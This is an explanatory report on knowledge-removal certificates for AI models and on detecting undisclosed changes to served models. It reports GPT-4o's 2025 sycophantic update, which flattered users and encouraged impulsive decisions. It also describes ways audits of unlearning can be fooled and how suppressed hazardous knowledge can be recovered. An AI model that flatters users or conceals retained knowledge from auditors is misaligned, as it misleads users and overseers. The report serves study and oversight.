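# Which Changes to a Deployed Model Should Void a Knowledge-Removal Certificate

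## What a knowledge-removal certificate claims and what can change after it

Machine unlearning means altering a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. A knowledge-removal certificate would be a third party's statement that one named model has passed specified tests for the absence of specified knowledge.

Machine unlearning exists because a language model doesn't keep each fact in a known place, as a database keeps its records. Training spreads the effect of the text over billions of numbers (the parameters, or weights), and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that there is no way to cleanly find one item among them and remove it. The sure way to keep a document's influence out of a model is to train a new model without it. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much,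 so researchers look for cheaper procedures that produce nearly the same result.

The oldest demand for knowledge removal comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers commonly read it as covering models trained on that data, though this is still disputed. Copyright holders want a model to stop reproducing a song or a book. Safety researchers want a model that cannot help someone make a pathogen, which means removing a whole body of knowledge, whichever documents it came from.

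An operator's own word is weak evidence that it has removed knowledge from a model. Unlearning tends to lower a model's accuracy, so the operator has a reason not to do it properly, and the person who asked for it cannot inspect the model to check. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites the photo-app company Everalbum and the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which kept personal data after explicit deletion requests. This is why there is interest in using an outside examiner. What the examiner could truthfully certify depends on which of two different promises the operator makes.

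### A guarantee about data

Computer scientists who speak of "certified" unlearning mean a mathematical promise about training data. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the forget set (here, the part to remove), $A$ the training algorithm and $U$ the unlearning algorithm. Following Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, $U$ is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning algorithm if, for every forget set and every set $S$ of possible resulting models,

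$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\bar{A}(D \setminus D_f) \in S] + \delta$$

and the inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged. $\bar{A}$ is a reference procedure that never sees the forget set; in the simplest versions it is plain retraining. Choose any feature a finished model might have. The chance of finding it in the unlearned model and the chance of finding it in a model made without the data then differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, give or take $\delta$. Retraining from scratch gives $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1 and at $\varepsilon = 1$ about 2.7. At $\varepsilon = 50$ it exceeds $10^{21}$ and constrains nothing.

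Most of the proofs require the training loss, the quantity that training drives down, to meet certain conditions, usually strong convexity (the loss has the shape of a bowl, with one lowest point) and smoothness (its slope never changes too abruptly). The losses of neural networks generally don't meet these conditions. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shows that even in ridge regression, one of the simplest statistical models, if there are roughly as many parameters as data points and the smoothness constant is held fixed, the strong-convexity constant shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

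*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the operator no longer has the training data and must work from a substitute dataset. It too assumes strong convexity, and its guarantee depends on a statistical distance between the two datasets, which in practice has to be estimated. Koloskova and colleagues place no conditions on the loss. They cap the size of the weights or of each update, fine-tune on the retained data and add random noise at every step, though too much noise ruins the model.

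This kind of guarantee applies to a procedure. An examiner can't determine $\varepsilon$ from a single weight file, because $\varepsilon$ compares two distributions over the models that might have been produced. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes an audit that instead tests the whole procedure. The auditor adds a random half of some candidate batches to the training data, runs training and then unlearning, and guesses from the final model which batches it had ever seen. If the guesses beat chance over repeated runs, they give a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$. Methods with proven guarantees had very small lower bounds, while popular heuristics, such as training the model to do badly on the forget set, often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. These tests used a standard image set and Shakespeare's text, and repeating the full training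 of a commercial language model for an audit is hardly practical. The audit also can't confirm that $\varepsilon$ is low, because the true value may be higher than the lower bound.

The definition suits a certificate that has to remain valid after the model changes. Pandey and colleagues require that the unlearned model leak nothing about the removed data even after arbitrary post-processing, and any later step that never touches the forget set counts as post-processing. Neither further training on unrelated data nor compression can therefore increase $\varepsilon$, though the proofs treat weights as exact real numbers and computers store rounded ones, which complicates this. A data-removal certificate with a sound proof would remain valid after nearly any change except the reintroduction of the removed data.

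It would also be nearly useless for biosecurity. Bogen and colleagues point out that removal works on discrete pieces of training data and cannot remove a general pattern learned across many of them, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. A model retrained without ten virology papers has $\varepsilon = 0$ for those papers but may still infer their contents from the remaining textbooks. Koloskova and colleagues likewise claim their guarantee for data points, not for topics.

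### A test for knowledge

The alternative is to test what the model can do. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) is a typical example. It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by experts at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous information, so that the benchmark reveals little of it. Successful unlearning lowers the score towards chance while scores on general tests stay high. The general tests are needed because a model that has broken down and answers "B" to every question also scores near chance.

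The forget set is now a set of questions or texts that stands for a topic, and choosing it well is difficult. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) studied requests to stop a model reciting particular songs and books. Forget sets assembled by matching text often led to weak suppression. A forget set chosen with the evaluation in mind stopped the recitation almost completely, but it also damaged the model's handling of material that nobody had asked to remove. A certificate therefore means almost nothing unless it names its forget set.

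A low score can mean either that the knowledge has been removed from the weights or that it has been suppressed, so that it no longer shows in answers but someone can recover it with little effort. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a formal account of how suppression can happen without removal. Changes to a model's last stage, which turns internal states into words, can leave almost no trace of a fact in the output, while the amount of information about it in the internal states depends on the earlier layers and stays above zero.

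*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a test of a model that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors. The researchers asked the model for an author's full name and supplied the opening of the answer sentence, up to the point where the name belongs. The model filled in the right name with high accuracy (a leakage score of about 0.9), so unlearning had mostly kept it from producing the answer sentence without removing the name.

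This is why a question set alone is a poor basis for a certificate. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) ranks checks on a model's answers as the weakest level of assurance. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) divides unlearning into three levels. The lowest, suppression, holds only against people who send ordinary prompts. The highest, true forgetting, would hold against people who have the weights, but the survey considers it an open problem for large language models.

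A recovery test helps distinguish removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge. The tester takes a copy of the unlearned model, tries to bring the knowledge back and measures how much returns. According to *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), testers usually do this by briefly fine-tuning the model or by supplying the beginning of the answer. Fine-tuning on virology teaches any model some virology, so the fair comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model learns it much faster, the knowledge was only suppressed. A pass shows only that a stated amount and kind of effort failed to restore the knowledge.

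Tern-7B is an invented model with 7 billion parameters. Its owner offers the weights for download and also runs the model as a paid chat service. An examiner tests it with 1,000 four-choice questions on hazardous virology, on which guessing would score 25%, give or take about 2.7 points by chance. Unlearning lowers Tern-7B's score from 61% to 26% and barely changes its scores on general tests. The examiner then fine-tunes a copy for 500 steps on virology texts that do not contain the answers. To pass, the copy's score must stay below 30%, and it scores 28%. The examiner certifies that Tern-7B lacks hazardous virology knowledge and records the questions, the texts, the number of steps and the 30% limit.

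No equivalent of the post-processing theorem guarantees that this certificate stays valid after the model changes. Any later training of Tern-7B is in effect another recovery test, but nobody has specified that test or measured its result.

### Who could issue one

No regulator or auditor appears to issue such certificates today. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and the guidance from data protection authorities, and concludes that companies using approximate unlearning have to verify the result, "yet no standard mechanisms exist". It also cites the French authority, CNIL, as saying that a company generally cannot yet identify a particular person inside its model, and may in principle refuse an erasure request because retraining costs so much. A 2025 position paper, *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, finds critical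 gaps between what unlearning can do and the regulatory uses its supporters have in mind.

Europe has certification under the GDPR for operations that process personal data, such as a login procedure. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gave an opinion on the criteria of one scheme, Europrivacy, as a European Data Protection Seal. TechGDPR's *GDPR certification*, a consultancy's account of guidance from the Croatian authority, reports that the certificate must identify the version of the product or service it applies to, a rule worth borrowing for knowledge-removal certificates.

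In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used model deletion as a penalty. *Forget Me Not?*, a law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, describes how the agency ordered Everalbum in 2021 to delete the models it had built on users' photos and to document the deletion. It also describes a 2022 settlement that imposed similar duties on Kurbo, a weight-management company, over children's data. Both companies had to delete whole models. The article raises the possibility that a court could instead bar a model from use until its owner certifies that the complainants' data are gone.

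The provider's own evidence will not fill the gap. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) scored eleven unlearning methods on forgetting, retained ability, resistance to attacks that reveal whose data the model had seen, and "auditability", meaning whether the provider can show the user any statistical trace of the deletion. No method satisfied all four. The paper's remedy is to train the unlearned model to show such a trace. When a user asks something, the *original* model drafts the answer, and a filter rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns too low a probability. The audit scores are then excellent, but an examiner who looked only at them would be certifying the unlearned model's weights while users received text written by the original model.

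An independent auditor faces problems of arithmetic, which Lin and colleagues work out in a game between an operator and a regulator. The operator chooses $\varepsilon$, trading model quality against the risk of a penalty. The auditor chooses a number $m$ of inspections, each at a cost, and a single failed inspection counts as non-compliance. The probability of detection is

$$1 - \xi^{m} e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

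where $\xi$ equals one minus $\delta$ and minus the false-alarm rate of a single inspection. A caught operator pays a fine and must unlearn again to a set standard. With $\xi = 1$, as in the main analysis, one inspection catches an operator at $\varepsilon = 3$ with 95% probability, and catching one at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ equally often takes thirty. Lin and colleagues find that announcing the intensity of inspection in advance serves the regulator better than keeping it secret.

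The formula somewhat overstates an auditor's ability to detect retained knowledge, because it assumes that each inspection is the most powerful test possible and that inspections of the same model err independently, which Lin and colleagues concede may not hold. False alarms deserve more attention than they get. With a 5% false-alarm rate per inspection, $\xi$ is about 0.95, and there is a 79% chance that at least one of thirty inspections would wrongly condemn an operator who had removed everything. Requiring a fresh test after every update is therefore not a safe default, since by the same calculation an honest owner would probably lose the certificate over thirty harmless updates.

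### What can change afterwards, and the three outcomes

What the examiner tested is the certified checkpoint, the exact saved set of weights, which a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) can name. What most users reach is the served system, meaning everything between them and those weights. Either can change the day after the certificate arrives. For Tern-7B the changes might run as follows:

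- **Further training.** The owner fine-tunes the model on medical conversations to make it a better clinic assistant. The weights move, and some of the text borders on virology.
- **Number format and sampling.** A hosting company rounds the weights from 16 bits to 4 so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, or alters the rule by which the software picks each next word.
- **Prompts, retrieval and tools.** The weights stay identical, but the chat service gets new standing instructions and a search tool that can fetch the very papers the model no longer knows.
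- **Distillation.** The owner trains a smaller model to imitate Tern-7B's answers. It has weights of its own, which no examiner has seen.
- **Third-party derivatives.** Strangers download Tern-7B, fine-tune it, merge it with other models and publish the results under new names.

Graßhoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for derived models that spread without transparency or traceability, and note that companies in the chain rarely know anyone more than one step away. They also describe models that learn continually from a stream of data, so they never have a final version to certify. Hutson and colleagues conclude that unlearning must be a continuing duty that extends to models derived from the original.

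After any such change, a certificate can be void, be suspended or carry over. If it is *void*, the owner may no longer cite it for the changed model and needs a new assessment to get another. If it is *suspended*, it is paused until a named re-test, after which it either resumes or ends. If it *carries over*, it extends to the changed model without a new test, based on an argument that the change could not have brought the knowledge back. When a certificate is wrongly carried over, people rely on a test of a different model. Voiding certificates too readily also does harm, because an owner who would lose the certificate over every security fix has a reason to delay the fix.

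## Recorded changes to models served under a fixed name

How often a certificate would come into question depends on how often providers change models already in use. For the large chat services, the public record covers some of these changes. Part of that record comes from outside researchers, and the rest from explanations providers gave after users complained.

### ChatGPT, March to June 2023

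By the summer of 2023 many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had become worse since its release. OpenAI denied having degraded it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two fixed versions of GPT-4 and of its predecessor GPT-3.5, one dated March 2023 and the other June. OpenAI offered both through its API, the interface by which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The researchers put the same questions to each version, kept OpenAI's default standing instructions and chose a setting that keeps random variation low. They ran eight tasks, and on four of them the results, in per cent, were:

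| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite? (1,000 numbers), correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions), correct | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions (100), answered directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| The same, with a prompt asking for an amoral chatbot | 78.0 | 31.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
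| Programming problems (50), code runs as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, after removing text that is not code | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

(A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

On 1,506 opinion-poll questions, GPT-4 gave an opinion 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them, but 27% of its opinions changed. Random variation explains only a little of that, since two runs of the same version differed on 2.8% of opinions for March and 7.0% for June. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

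Outsiders could measure the difference between the versions but had no account of what OpenAI had changed. Willison (2023), a software developer, thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". *ChatLog* (Tu et al., 2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores through the year and found that they moved in steps, between March and April and again between June and July. On a reading-comprehension test, the score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. These steps suggest that OpenAI replaced the model at particular moments, but this is an inference from the scores.

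### Changed behaviour and changed ability

The first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues reported a larger fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes, from 97.6% to 2.4%, but all 500 numbers in that test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. In most cases neither version did the divisions needed to check a number. They interpreted this to mean that both versions were equally bad at the task and only the default guess had changed.

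In the final paper, which includes 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites probably explains why this result differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's. They used products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so that no quick check would reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, and the March version recognised numbers divisible by 2 or 5.

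The wider objection is that a model's behaviour can change a lot while its capabilities stay mostly the same. Capabilities come mostly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which providers don't repeat for an update. Fine-tuning is cheap and done regularly, and it can bring out a capability or suppress it. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability. The programming results support that conclusion. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running, but with the marks removed it solved more problems than the March version.

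The distinction between capability and behavior matters a great deal for removed knowledge, though a user whose prompts have stopped working may not care about it. A certificate covers what the model can do, but the examiner mostly observes what it does. Unlearning that only suppresses knowledge leaves the capability in place, so a routine update to tone or helpfulness might bring it out again without teaching the model any virology.

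An update can also lower a model's score without changing its knowledge. Suppose an update makes Tern-7B, the invented model with the virology certificate, write a sentence of explanation before choosing an answer, but the examiner's marking software expects a single letter. The score would fall, and the removal would look more thorough than before.

An unchanged total would not be very reassuring either, because many answers can change without changing the score, some becoming right and others wrong, as GPT-3.5's exam results show. Near chance level, most changed answers are different guesses, so the examiner would have to ask each question several times, with the options shuffled, and look for questions that the model now gets right every time.

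### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The assumption that updates leave a model's capabilities unchanged is also weaker than it was in 2023. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. Each kept the same name but involved new post-training (the training that follows pre-training and shapes how the model answers). The April 2025 update was meant to handle users' feedback and memory better and to include "fresher data", which is an obvious way for a model to gain new knowledge without a change of name.

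That update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a fuller account. In the reinforcement-learning stage of post-training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training shifts the weights towards high-scoring answers. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's initial view was that this and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

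Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that users were complaining by the weekend. By Sunday OpenAI agreed, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chat service adds to every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, people using "GPT-4o" had the old model, the new one, the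 new one with different instructions, and the old one again.

OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that it had included too little detail in its release notes. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, to add sycophancy tests and an optional early trial for users, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

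OpenAI's April update is worrying for knowledge-removal certificates because the change was so ordinary. An owner listing updates that might affect hazardous knowledge would probably not have included a new thumbs-up signal, and reviewing each change separately would have missed an effect that came from the combination. OpenAI says it tests whether models that may be at the frontier can help with biological weapons, but it did not state whether the April update went through those tests.

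### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

A served model can also change without retraining. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and hardware that run Claude models.

**Routing.** From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 were wrongly sent to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made it much more common, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. For customers who bought access through Amazon's cloud service, the rate peaked at 0.18%, and for those who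 used Google's, it stayed below 0.0004%.

**Corrupted output.** On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which then occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context. For example, an English answer might contain a Thai word. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

**Token selection.** Claude chooses each token at random from the most probable candidates. On Google's TPU chips, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so the steps could produce different top candidates, and the most probable one was sometimes dropped. In late August, Anthropic's engineers fixed the mismatch and removed an older workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates. After the removal, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results,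 but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

Users began reporting the problem in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. On 12 September, it announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It published a postmortem on 17 September, and the routing fix reached the last platform the next day, about six weeks after the fault began. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

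All of this happened without a new model release. A certificate that identified the weights by their hash would have remained accurate throughout, although users were getting different output. Re-testing the service might not have revealed the problem. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about eight of the 1,000 questions in Tern-7B's exam would have gone to the wrong servers, changing the score by at most 0.8 points, well within the 2.7 points that chance allows. If unlearning had only moved a correct answer from first place to second, a fault that deletes the first candidate could reveal it.

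### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces a month of complaints to three changes in products built around the models. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium to shorten long waits. It told users in the program, but most stayed on the new default, and it reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test.

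The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. Anthropic shipped it on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only as part of its investigation, and one of them showed a 3% drop for two models. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April and now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

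Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected. In March and April 2026, what a person received therefore depended on both the model's name and the product they used.

Public notices can contain much less than this. OpenAI's first entry in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on its status page on 27 October, listed three affected parts of the API and announced an investigation into "a potential issue" without giving a cause.

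### What a dated name promises

Providers use two kinds of name for the models in their APIs. A snapshot is a fixed version, usually with a date in its name, such as the March and June versions that Chen and colleagues compared. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a name of this kind. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed. A certificate issued for an alias would not be tied to a specific model, since the next version would inherit it automatically.

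A snapshot is the better choice, but it identifies only a version of the model. Anthropic's 2025 faults arose in the routing and token selection around the model, so requesting a particular version would not have protected customers from them. Snapshots can also be short-lived. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept them for only a few months and expected developers to move on, so within a year a certificate tied to one would have covered a model that was no longer available. Customers must also trust the provider that a dated name still refers to the same weights, because they cannot compute a hash without the file. Outside monitoring can sometimes catch an undisclosed change, but only by its effects on the output.

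None of these investigations measured whether unlearned knowledge had returned. The sensitive questions that Chen and colleagues used came closest, but they measured willingness to answer rather than knowledge. We therefore cannot estimate from these incidents how often an update would break a knowledge-removal certificate. They do show that competent providers, testing in good faith, released changes whose effects their tests had missed. A provider's report that an update passed its usual checks is therefore a weak reason to carry a certificate over, unless those checks included the forget-set questions and the recovery test.

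## How an outsider can tell that a served model has changed

A rule that voids a certificate when the model changes works only if someone can detect the change. A customer who cannot inspect the weights can still send the same requests at two different times and compare the responses. A language model's output is normally partly random, so a single changed response is weak evidence that the model changed. The methods below therefore collect many responses at each time and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

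The comparison needs a baseline. If the weights are public, as with Tern-7B, the examiner can run the certified checkpoint on a separate machine and use its answers as the baseline. For a closed model, the only baseline is the service's own earlier answers. The examiner would have to record them on the day of certification and trust the provider that the service was running the certified weights that day.

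### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of a Wikipedia article. They collect an average of ten answers per prompt, up to 50 tokens long, from the service and the same number from the reference model. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

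where $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the reference model, $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the service, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the models are identical, answers resemble each other as much across the two groups as within them, and the sum is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two arbitrary groups and recompute the statistic many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least the observed value.

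The test's median power (the share of real changes it detects) was 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate for changes such as rounding the weights to fewer bits or watermarking the text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues infer that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one subject, and say this may matter for unlearning.

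The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take 100 prompts from real conversations, send each to the service once and run each 100 times on a local copy of the reference model. The local copy then scores every answer. For each token, it looks up how high that token stood in its own ordering of candidates, and the score is the average logarithm of those ranks. The service's answer falls at some percentile among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, every percentile is equally likely, so the $n$ percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

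$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th smallest percentile, and the fraction subtracted from it is where that percentile would fall if the percentiles were evenly spaced.

This test reliably detected hidden instructions in the system prompt, and it detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. It often detected 4-bit rounding, but both it and the MMD test missed 8-bit rounding in two of the three models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for MMD on three small models, with power below 20% and usually close to the false-alarm rate. This power is much lower than the median Gao and colleagues report. Because two other groups found the same weakness, an examiner shouldn't rely on a small text-based test to detect 8-bit weights.

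### Comparing a single token

These tests are cheap enough for an occasional audit, but continuous monitoring can be too expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate that running the MMD test every hour for a year would cost $146 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. They also mention DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

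Their own method costs $0.14 a year. It sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its top candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them). The auditor does this ten times before and ten times after the suspected change, averages the log-probability of each candidate, and computes

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

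where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for candidate $i$. Shuffling again gives the p-value. One letter is enough because fine-tuning usually shifts all the weights a little, and the log-probabilities show shifts that are too small to change the chosen word. On altered copies of five open models, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

The exception is LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small add-on. It was hard to detect with any of the methods that Chauvin and colleagues compared. But they used a very low learning rate, and in one small model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one ordinary fine-tuning step. Zhu and colleagues used a larger add-on and a learning rate a hundred times higher, and their test detected the change early. The size of the update probably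 matters more than the technique, so a small LoRA update could go unnoticed.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most probable reply. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero. Most prompts then always produce the same first token, but a border input sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights is likely to break the tie. For a small change to the weights in direction $h$, the signal-to-noise ratio at temperature $\tau$ satisfies

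$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\, h^{T} J^{T}\, \Sigma(p)\, J\, h$$

where $J$ describes how the tokens' scores respond to the weights and $\Sigma(p)$ is the covariance of the output, which is zero when one token has all the probability. With a single leading token, $\Sigma(p)$ shrinks much faster than $\tau^2$ as the temperature falls, so the signal vanishes. With a tie, $\Sigma(p)$ doesn't vanish, and the ratio grows without limit.

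To find border inputs, the auditor sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one reply. This search found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, and on most services it takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference. At every later check, the auditor samples each input three more times and compares how often each token appears with the reference. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. For detecting a single fine-tuning step, the method's area under the ROC curve was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

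### Monitoring over months

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. Border inputs can also cause false alarms, because three draws from an unbroken, even tie will all agree a quarter of the time.

Changes are hard to detect from outside because inference isn't exactly repeatable. A server processes requests in batches, and the number of other customers' requests in a batch slightly alters the rounding. Successive requests may also go to different kinds of chip. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with random choice switched off, and found that the output never exactly matched that of their own copies of the same models. An auditor therefore needs a threshold above the ordinary noise, and some real changes will fall below it.

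Stability Monitor, a system from the company Project VAIL, deals with repeated testing directly. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe how it sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each prompt it computes the energy distance between the old vectors $X$ and the new vectors $Y$,

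$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are second draws from the same collections. It then sums the distances over all prompts and obtains a p-value by shuffling. Evidence accumulates from check to check as e-values, a kind of statistic designed to keep false alarms under control however often the auditor looks. When the total crosses a threshold, the system records a change and takes the latest sample as its new baseline.

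In trials on locally hosted models, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the version, the inference software and the number format, and the system detected each change at the next check. These changes included rounding a 14-billion-parameter model to 8 bits, so a larger sample may succeed where the smaller tests failed. The system took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD test to services that choose between software tools, comparing how often they select each tool for a fixed set of requests.

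### Undisclosed changes on live services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them differed from the original Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that alter the output. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that one of them, Liang, co-founded that company.

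The log-probability study ran for longer. For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour. They counted a change only if the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched |
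|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
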